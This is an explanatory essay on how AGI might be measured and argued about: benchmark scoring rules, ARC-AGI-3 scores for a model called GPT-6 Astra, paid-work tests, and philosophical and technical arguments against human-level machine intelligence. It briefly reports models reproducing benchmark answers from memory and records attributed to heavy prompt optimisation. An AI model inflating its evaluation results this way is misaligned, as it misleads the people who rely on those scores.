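Neither model in the table is current, and Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the score listed no newer ones in August 2026. Anyone who scored a 2026 model would have to decide how to treat its tools. GPT-5 got zero for memory storage because it could not keep learning from recent experience, but many agents now save notes and read them later. ZDNet Korea's *GPT-5는 기억상실증 걸린 천재… MIT·스탠퍼드의 AGI진단, 근거는?* reports a warning from Hendrycks's team that such aids can hide a weakness, for example when a model relies on a search engine because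 it can't reliably recall what it learned in training. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including built-in tools, and give the people in the comparison the same tools. An agent with good notes might get nearly full marks for memory under their approach but almost nothing under that of Hendrycks's team.

In ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*, Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, gives a 50% chance that some model will score 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His threshold is lower than the paper's 100%, and a model could reach it with full marks in nine domains and only half marks for memory storage.

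### How the combining rule changes the score

Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 10% in the tenth. Its overall score depends heavily on the rule.

| Rule | Calculation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (9 × 90 + 10) / 10 | 82% |
| Geometric mean | (90⁹ × 10)^(1/10) | about 72% |
| Harmonic mean | 10 / (9/90 + 1/10) | 50% |
| Weakest domain | lowest of the ten | 10% |

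Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. That is reasonable if abilities can replace one another, or if most tasks need only a few of them. The lowest score is a better guide when a task needs all of them, since an agent that forgets what the client said yesterday may fail however well it writes. According to ZDNet Korea, Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which is an argument against using the mean.

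All four rules give the same result at the paper's official threshold of 100%, because a system can average 100% only by getting full marks everywhere. Below 100%, the choice of rule affects how close a system seems to be and whether it passes a lower threshold such as Khoja's.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single rule. He uses a formula that covers the whole range:

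score = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

The domain scores are s, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean when p is −1. Fourati's measure averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. The system in the example above would get about 70%. GPT-5 gets 24%, although Fourati puts its arithmetic mean at 58%.

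Most of that drop comes from GPT-5's zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16%. This is a flaw in the measure, because the result depends heavily on the number he chooses. If he had used 1%, which is hardly different from zero, the geometric mean would have been about 39% and his combined measure about 36% instead of 24%. He cites GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2 as support for the 24%, but percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

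*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule. A system's score for each family of abilities, such as memory or tool use, is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and its score in every family must pass a threshold. To reach the level labelled "AGI", the system must also sustain self-improvement, which is far more than Legg's minimal AGI requires.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two set-ups

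The ARC-AGI tests grew out of Chollet's view that intelligence is efficient learning. In ARC-AGI-3, the system plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A system's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

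Scores on the test rose very quickly. In April 2026 Chollet said that even the top models scored below 1% and that any rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5. By September Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", software that uses OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory.

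OpenAI had found the main reason for such gaps in July, while investigating the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol produces private reasoning before each action, but the official software deleted this reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

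Astra's two set-ups differ in much the same way. The standard one lets the model keep only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it did, while its score with the adapter never fell below 96.7%. Other models can benefit too. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% in the official results.

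ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. The standard set-up compares all models under the same conditions, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter is closer to how people use Astra. It also allows a fairer comparison with human players, who remember their plans from one move to the next, because it keeps the model's own reasoning. Keeping that reasoning gives the model no hints about the games, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites researchers who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. Even 62.7% is higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, but the two figures come from different sets of games.

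IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that intelligence tests can overstate or understate ability. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to people's body language, while a capable test-taker can fail because the procedure is unfamiliar. Sol's 13.3% score was low partly because the procedure was unfamiliar.

A perfect score could still be misleading about AGI. Astra, using the adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but this comparison counts only experience within the game and not the vast amount of text and practice in Astra's training, which Chollet's definition also counts. ARC Prize itself does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures fluid intelligence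 and efficient adaptation, and that there will probably never be a single test for something general.

### Tests of paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to the economic definition in OpenAI's charter. Evaluators give AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and count how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for Astra.

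The index has no threshold for AGI. If "most economically valuable work" means more than half of these projects, Fable 5.2 falls short. Even a score of 51% would not show that a system is AGI, because remote freelance projects are only part of the economy and equalling a professional is not the same as outperforming one. A client also can't tell in advance which projects the agent will get right, so someone has to check every result. At a success rate of 41.3%, they also have to redo more than half of the projects, which uses up part of the saving.

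Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* presents the charter definition alongside Astra's results on other tests of computer work, which vary widely. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers multi-step workflows, 59.3% on the office tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. Whether Astra scores above half therefore depends on which test is used to measure "work".

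Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed judging an AI by whether it could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues like that the test uses a complex real task, but worry that profit is dangerous as the sole target. In one real-world case, according to Huxiu, an AI running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved time off too readily, and lost $62,000 in four months.

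### The ten-task test and the 1911 test

According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage would take success on at least eight of their ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. A system could therefore fail any two tasks and still meet the threshold, although missing the jokes in a film is a much more basic failure than not writing a great screenplay. Morris and colleagues raised a related problem with an earlier list of five tasks by Marcus, which included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They thought that failing some of the tasks might show that a system was not AGI, but that passing them all might not be enough to show that it was.

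Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). If the training data contained no later physics, success would be hard to explain as recall.

The test would be difficult to run fairly. There is much less text from before 1911 than on today's internet, so a failure could reflect a lack of data. Whoever wrote the prompt would also know the answer and might steer the system towards it, whereas Einstein had to recognise that the problem was worth years of work. The system could also build on ideas available by 1911, including Einstein's own principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and the geometry he would need, which mathematicians had developed.

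Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but his test covers only a small part of that range. Passing it is also far harder than matching a typical person, since almost no physicist could have done it. A system that passed would provide very strong evidence of scientific creativity, but it might still be unable to manage an office.

### Verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

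The AGI Society compared Astra with many proposed tests, starting with Turing's imitation game, for which it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. For example, a stronger internal model at OpenAI produced the company's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, and Astra formalised and verified it. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports the society's conclusion that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is AGI.

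Forrester reached the opposite verdict, using a definition it had published 13 months earlier. According to Diario TI, the criteria are learning, collaboration and building tools. Forrester's analysts concede that Astra's learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is unreliable, but they still call it "competent AGI", the first of their four stages. DeepMind's similarly named Competent level differs because it requires a comparison with skilled adults.

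The table below applies the tests in this section to Astra.

| Test | Standard applied | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester's definition | Learning, collaboration and tool-building | Meets all three, with close supervision | AGI, but "barely competent" |
| Levels of AGI | Median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | No agreed list of tasks | At least Emerging; Competent undecided |
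| Ten faculties | Above the human median in all ten | Good tests missing for several faculties | Undecided |
| Ten-domain score | 100% | Only older models scored; GPT-5 got 57% | Undecided |
| ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter | Human efficiency at unfamiliar games | 99.9% | Passes, though ARC Prize does not count this as AGI |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Solving all the games from its own notes | 62.7% | Falls short |
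| Remote Labor Index | More than half of projects, on one reading of "most" | About 21% | Not AGI |
| 1911 test | Deriving general relativity from earlier knowledge | Its training data already contains the theory | Cannot take the test |

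## Arguments that no machine can reach human-level general intelligence

AGI here means AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, judged by what it can do. Since the 1960s, philosophers and computer scientists have offered several arguments that no machine can reach this level. If any of them is sound, AGI by 2030 is impossible, whatever current models score on tests.

### Gödel's theorem

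In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that human mathematicians can do something that no machine can, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take any consistent system F of axioms and rules that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it would contradict itself, so a consistent F cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. The argument then runs:

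1. Everything a machine can prove follows from some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove F's sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So no machine can match a human mathematician.

The usual reply is that premise 3 claims more than Gödel proved. He showed that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional too. To know that G itself is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and people have no general way of telling, least of all for a system complicated enough to describe a large AI. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a related point in 1962 with a sentence equivalent to "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this hardly makes Lucas less intelligent. Similarly, a machine that could not prove its own G might still do any job in mathematics.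 Majumdar uses related theorems to argue that a system cannot certify itself as AGI, but a system could be an AGI without being able to prove it.

Penrose concludes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *The Singularity* (2010) that even if Penrose is right, the brain would still be a physical mechanism, and engineers might one day build a device that uses the same processes.

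### Embodied skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that AI researchers had misunderstood human skill. An experienced driver slows down before a junction without consulting a rule about speeds and distances, because years of practice have given them a feel for the situation.

1. Human intelligence depends on bodily know-how and a sense of what matters in a situation, which people cannot write down as explicit rules.
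2. A computer can only follow explicit rules.
3. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

This was a strong criticism of the AI of its time, when programmers tried to write out human knowledge as symbols and rules. Premise 2 is much weaker against neural networks. A network follows exact rules of arithmetic, but nobody gives it a rule for recognising a face, and its engineers usually could not state one. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus's view allows for this, since the brain could be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, as a neural network does.

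*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) makes a modern version of the argument, claiming that developers could never obtain suitable training data for practical intelligence because it operates below the level of consciousness. But cameras and motion sensors can record what a skilled person does even if that person can't explain it. If some skills also require a body, that is a problem for models trained only on text, but engineers can give a machine a body.

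### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith's main argument is more general. They divide systems into "logic systems", whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations, and complex systems, whose parts and surroundings keep changing one another. A complex system is never in equilibrium, its behaviour depends on context, and it has no fixed set of possible states. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems.

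1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system, whether by writing equations or by training a neural network.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

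They support premise 3 with the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so a large group's total wealth should grow by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a decline of about 5% a round. If many players start with $100, their average wealth after 20 rounds should be about $265, while the median player has about $35.

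Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training minimises a model's average error on past examples. A low error on these guarantees a low error on new ones only if the new ones come from the same distribution. They argue that human life is non-ergodic and always produces situations outside the old distribution, so the guarantee never applies.

Their own example shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to learn. Anyone who watches the gamble for a few dozen rounds can work out the two factors and their odds, and that a player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each time will typically get slowly richer. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple case doesn't generalise to real complex systems. That may be true, but the obstacle is then that the rules themselves change unpredictably, which non-ergodicity alone does not establish. Nor is a machine certain to fail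 because it has no guarantee that its experience will prepare it for next year, since people have no such guarantee either.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains respond well to such situations without preparation, and call this ability intelligence. They also describe themselves as strict materialists, so their view implies that some physical systems can cope with a non-ergodic world. This leaves the question of why an artificial system could not.

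Their answer depends on what "adequate" means in premise 3. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport discusses their earlier book and finds that they demand a nearly perfect model. Weather forecasters have no perfect model of the atmosphere, but their forecasts for tomorrow are useful. Rapaport argues that an AGI likewise only has to act about as well as people do, and people act on incomplete models. A self-driving car, for example, needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but nobody has to prove that it will never crash.

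Rapaport also separates two claims that the book treats as one: that we know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems fully, and that no such method can exist. The book gives detailed evidence for the first claim, but its conclusion depends on the second. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof that nobody will ever invent the necessary mathematics. They appeal instead to the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

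Premise 1 is also doubtful, because a system could match human performance without modelling the human brain, just as engineers can design aircraft without an adequate model of a bird.

### Replies about neural networks and benchmarks

In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith answer two common objections. The first comes from the universal approximation theorems, which state that a neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. If intelligence is a function from situations to responses, some network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems don't show that training will find this network, that they assume a fixed range of inputs, and that human intelligence may not be one stable function. This is a good reply, because the theorems remove one possible obstacle, a limit on what networks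 can represent, but are not evidence that developers can overcome the others.

The second objection is that AI already does well on tests of general ability. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of these tests are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model could not solve reliably. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official answers from memory. When a successor, SWE-bench Pro, came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of this gap exists because the new problems are longer and harder.

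The audit's findings could mean that scores are too high or too low, since memorised answers raise a score and faulty tests lower it. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that a bad benchmark fails to establish that machines have an ability, but does not show that they lack it. They still predict that constantly renewed tests will support their view, because they expect machines to fail on any sequence of text that was not in the training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost every long prompt is a new sequence and machines do not fail on all of them. If they mean unfamiliar kinds of problems, GPT-6 Astra's results on the games of ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against their prediction.

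### A theorem about learning human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues claim to have the kind of mathematical proof that Landgrebe and Smith lack. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so some algorithm for it exists, but they argue that nobody can find one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

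They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, for which

probability that A's behaviour is appropriate ≥ chance + ε

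If there are 100 possible behaviours and 5 are appropriate in each situation, chance is 5%. The margin ε can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink too fast as situations get longer. She only has to succeed with a probability that is not negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

They compare it with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver sees strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. The solver knows that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and has to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect every method of solving it to take an impractical amount of time on long inputs.

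If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. She would treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best one clearly beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If none did, she could conclude with high confidence that there was no such program. The overall argument is:

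1. Building human-level AI by machine learning requires solving AI-by-Learning.
2. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. There is no fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance.
4. So there is no fast way to build human-level AI by machine learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even one of its major capacities, and that apparent successes are "decoys". If this were right, the methods that produced today's models could not produce AGI by 2030.

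In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies the mistake. D is the distribution of human behaviour in premise 1, but in premise 2 the method has to work for any distribution from which a computer can draw examples efficiently. In one such distribution, the correct label is one digit of an encrypted version of the string. A short program that contains the key would predict every label, but a learner without the key would have almost no chance of finding that program. The theorem holds because premise 2 covers cases like this.

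Human behaviour is much more structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learning method could exploit this structure and still be useless for finding encryption keys. To complete the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour itself is hard to learn, but they define human behaviour only informally.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago. The reasoning would even imply that no machine can learn to separate dark images from bright ones.

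A defender of the proof could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones that are impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for long calculations, and a learner that also sees the intermediate steps may have a much easier problem. If the examples leave out essential information, such as a secret key, failure to learn is unsurprising and gives little evidence about intelligence.

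Giving Dr. Ingenia ideal conditions does not fix the proof either. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the problem is intractable with perfect data, it must be at least as hard with real data. But they also made the problem harder by requiring success on any distribution of data. Learning methods also have built-in biases towards some patterns. Convolutional networks, for example, were designed to suit natural images. A child presumably starts with biases that suit human life, which would help explain why children learn to behave like people in a few years.

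Current language models give a further reason to doubt that the theorem covers human behaviour. A random string of letters is almost never an appropriate reply to a page of text, so chance performance is close to zero, and the models do far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues say that rigorous tests reveal large differences between the models and people. Such differences matter for the claim of human-level ability, but they don't reduce performance to chance, the level the theorem is about.

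Guerzhoy's reply refutes an argument against AGI but doesn't argue that AGI can be reached. He acknowledges that nobody has proved that human behaviour is easy to learn.

### Constraints at several levels

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) makes the more limited claim that no single technical advance can produce AGI and that making current models larger will not be enough. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is symbol grounding, the connection between a system's internal symbols and the things they stand for. Others include causal reasoning, taking part in institutions, and dealing with people who have private information and different interests.

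1. General intelligence has to satisfy constraints at several levels of description, such as the computational, the evolutionary, the legal and the economic.
2. The constraints at one level cannot be reduced to those at another.
3. If constraints cannot be reduced to one another, progress on one does not by itself bring progress on the others.
4. So no single advance, and no amount of scaling alone, can produce AGI.

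Premise 2 relies on a 1974 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor that sciences such as economics cannot be reduced to physics. Money, for example, can consist of coins, paper or entries in a database, so no physical description fits all money and nothing else. Bakshi admits to extending this argument to AI by analogy.

Even if premise 2 is true, premise 3 does not follow from it. Irreducibility is a relation between descriptions, so it does not prevent one cause from having effects at several levels. Economics is not reducible to biology, but a vaccine can improve both people's health and their wages. Similarly, training on more text could improve both a model's causal reasoning and its grasp of contracts, even if the concepts of cause and contract cannot be translated into each other. Fodor's example also supports the case for machine intelligence, since a property that can exist in many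 physical forms might exist in a computer.

Some of the legal constraints concern a machine's status more than its ability. Bakshi argues that an agent must be accountable for its commitments because contract law requires accountability. But a machine could negotiate and draft a contract as well as any lawyer without being legally recognized as a party to it.

Bakshi offers five predictions that evidence could refute. The first is that progress on symbol grounding will not carry over to causal reasoning. A correlation above 0.7 between scores on the two kinds of test, across at least ten families of leading models, would count against it. This is a poor test of transfer, because differences in budget between models can also make scores on unrelated skills correlate strongly.

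The main historical example is also out of date. OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, and the best entry in the 2025 competition on the second version scored only about 24%. Bakshi takes this drop as a sign that gains on one test disappear on the next. But scores on the third version rose sharply between April and September 2026. Developers may have trained for that kind of game, so the rise does not prove that abilities transfer, but the drop in scores on each new test is no longer good evidence that they can't.

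### Brain emulation

The best-known positive argument starts from the fact that general intelligence already exists in human brains. Chalmers gives it in this form:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI of at least human level before long.

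He defines a machine as a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of the heart do. Emulation means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Things that could prevent it include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate bans.

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block reject premise 3, arguing that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he also avoids the issue by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. This measure fits the definitions of AGI that forecasters use, because an emulation that could do all of an accountant's work would affect accountants whether or not it was conscious.

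Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Chalmers supports it by arguing that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as we like, and that neuroscience shows no sign of reaching a limit. Landgrebe and Smith attack a stronger version, based on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. They point out that the principle is a conjecture, and object that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, as well as the brain's surroundings, which nobody could measure in full.

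They are probably right about the measurement, but Chalmers requires only approximate patterns of behaviour. A living brain keeps working while its molecules move at random and some of its cells die, so an emulation probably doesn't need the exact state of every particle. Rapaport adds that human intelligence covers a wide range, and an AGI has to fall somewhere within it but doesn't have to duplicate any particular person. Nobody yet knows how much detail would be enough, which makes premise 2 uncertain as a prediction about technology.

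Landgrebe and Smith finally object that even a perfect simulation would follow only one of the brain's possible histories and could not predict an open environment. But a simulation connected to cameras and microphones would not need to predict its environment, because it could respond to new events as the original brain would. The theorem from van Rooij and colleagues does not apply to emulation either, because it concerns learning from examples of behaviour, whereas emulation would copy the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

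The emulation argument therefore makes a strong case that human-level AI is possible in principle, at least for anyone who accepts that the brain is a physical system, but it does not support a date as early as 2030. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries, and his premises include no measure of the rate of progress. People who thought human-level AI was possible had already given very different dates. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030, using estimates of when brain emulation would become feasible. Chalmers thought that most neuroscientists considered such estimates too optimistic. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than half.

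Developers also built current AI systems, such as GPT-6 Astra, without scanning a brain, and they could reach AGI long before anyone can emulate one. Even a reliable date for the first brain emulation would only be the latest date by which human-level AI was likely to arrive.

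## Abilities that current AI methods are said to lack

Human-level AI may be possible in principle and still be beyond what current methods can produce by 2030. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that industry leaders disagreed about this in January 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. Demis Hassabis thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, because AI could not yet learn continuously or from a few examples, and needed better long-term memory, reasoning and planning. Other critics say AI also lacks a model of the physical world, reliability and original ideas. Forecasters cannot predict when a breakthrough will happen by extending a trend, so they need to know which of these gaps are closing without a breakthrough.

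### Gary Marcus on scaling

Developers have relied for years on scaling laws, which relate a model's error in predicting text to the resources spent on training it. In simplified form,

error = a × C^(−b)

C is computing power, and researchers fit the constants a and b to earlier models. If b is 0.05, every tenfold increase in computing power lowers the error by about 11%. Gary Marcus argues that such laws only summarise past results and can stop holding, as Moore's law about the number of transistors on a chip did. In an October 2025 lecture covered by R&D World, he saw signs that this had begun, saying that Meta's Llama 4 "fell off the curve" and that GPT-5 was "just okay" after three years of promotion. Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a classic defence of relying on computing power, has since praised Marcus's argument that language models are limited.

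Marcus is right that the scaling laws are empirical. They also cover only prediction error, so developers can't use them to predict when a model will be able to run a project. But two disappointing models don't show that progress has slowed. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 20 points in about 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and 24 points in the next 15 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2.

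Developers achieved those gains partly by enlarging models and partly by rewarding them for solving problems and giving them tools and more time to reason. Enlarging text predictors may therefore bring diminishing returns while progress continues by other means. Greg Brockman expects larger models and these other methods to reinforce each other, because a more capable starting model makes fewer mistakes when it practises. Marcus has a further objection that doesn't depend on the trend. He thinks these models often fail on problems unlike those in their training, and that sequence prediction is only one of the many parts of a mind.

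### Learning after training

Engineers normally stop adjusting a language model's parameters after training. What the model works out during a task exists only in its context, the text it can read at that moment, and is lost unless other software saves it. By contrast, a new employee is usually much better at the job after six months.

Agents get around this by writing notes. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games in a compact algebraic notation it had invented for objects, rules and unfinished plans. Huxiu objects that Astra discards the notation after each task, so nothing accumulates. Whether an agent keeps its notes depends partly on how the test is set up. In a robot test from November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave each model five practice runs at a task, let it keep only the notes and code it had written, then scored it on ten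 new scenes.

Notes work best for knowledge that fits into words. They can record that a client dislikes phone calls, but written advice on tennis does not make anyone a good player. A long-serving agent would also have to find the right note among many thousands. Developers can instead retrain the model. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three months, but a general update does not include what one company's agent has learned about that company. Better notes and frequent updates have made the gap less important in practice, but the model still stays fixed while it works, which critics identify as the cause.

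### Learning from few examples

Speaking to Musser in September 2026, Joscha Bach objected that models learn from most of the internet and use vast computing power for even the simplest query. Yann LeCun estimates that a typical model learns from 20 trillion tokens or more, with a token being roughly a word. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 150,000 years to read that much.

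A common reply is that training has to provide what humans get from evolution as well as what they learn in childhood. However, the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, less than a 100,000th of the size of the training text, so evolution cannot have passed down that much information. It could have passed down a very good way of learning, and nobody has shown that current methods find an equally good one. Once trained, though, models can learn some new tasks quickly, as Astra did with the ARC-AGI-3 games. Bach's objection therefore applies better to training than to what a model can do afterwards.

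His complaint about computing power has good support. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that when the company Robocurve had Astra use robotic arms to stand three bottles upright, the AI processing cost an average of $164.34 per attempt. Better control software reduced this to $12.72 without any change to the model. By comparison, ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses during a whole session of ARC Prize's games would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity. The tasks differ, and the price of AI processing covers more than electricity, but even the lower robot figure is about 2,000 times as high, which is too large a gap for those differences to matter much.

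If AGI is defined by performance, poor data efficiency would delay it mainly in work where examples are scarce, such as treating rare diseases or handling unfamiliar objects.

### A model of the physical world

LeCun thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. His argument, as he gave it at Davos and in a talk that IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) covers, runs roughly as follows:

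1. To plan, an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions.
2. Language models learn to predict words, which works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are fairly predictable.
3. Most information about the physical world is much harder to predict, and text captures little of it.
4. So training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence.

As evidence, he points out that AI can pass the bar exam, yet there are no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. His company is building "world models" that learn from video and are meant to predict what will happen to objects, at a more abstract level than the individual pixels of the next frame.

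LeCun also concludes that sight alone gives a small child as much data as the largest models get from text, as IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reports. At three bytes per token, a model's 30 trillion tokens of training text come to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, which makes about 115 terabytes.

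The comparison is weaker than it seems, because successive glances at a room are nearly identical and most of those bytes add nothing new. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data and still have human-level intelligence. They do touch, hear and move, so LeCun can still maintain that intelligence requires contact with the world, but the number of terabytes isn't evidence for that claim. The comparison also conflicts with Bach's objection that children learn from very little data, since they don't if all those bytes count as data.

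A more direct problem is that leading models no longer learn from text alone. Astra can interpret images, and *FlowBench* (2026) found it more accurate than people in every category of questions about distances and positions in real scenes. People judged relations, such as which object is closer, correctly 87.2% of the time, compared with 94.2% for Astra. On questions that depended on a distance threshold, people were correct 71.3% of the time and Astra 85.6%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. In simulated scenes, people did better than all the models that had no extra training for the task.

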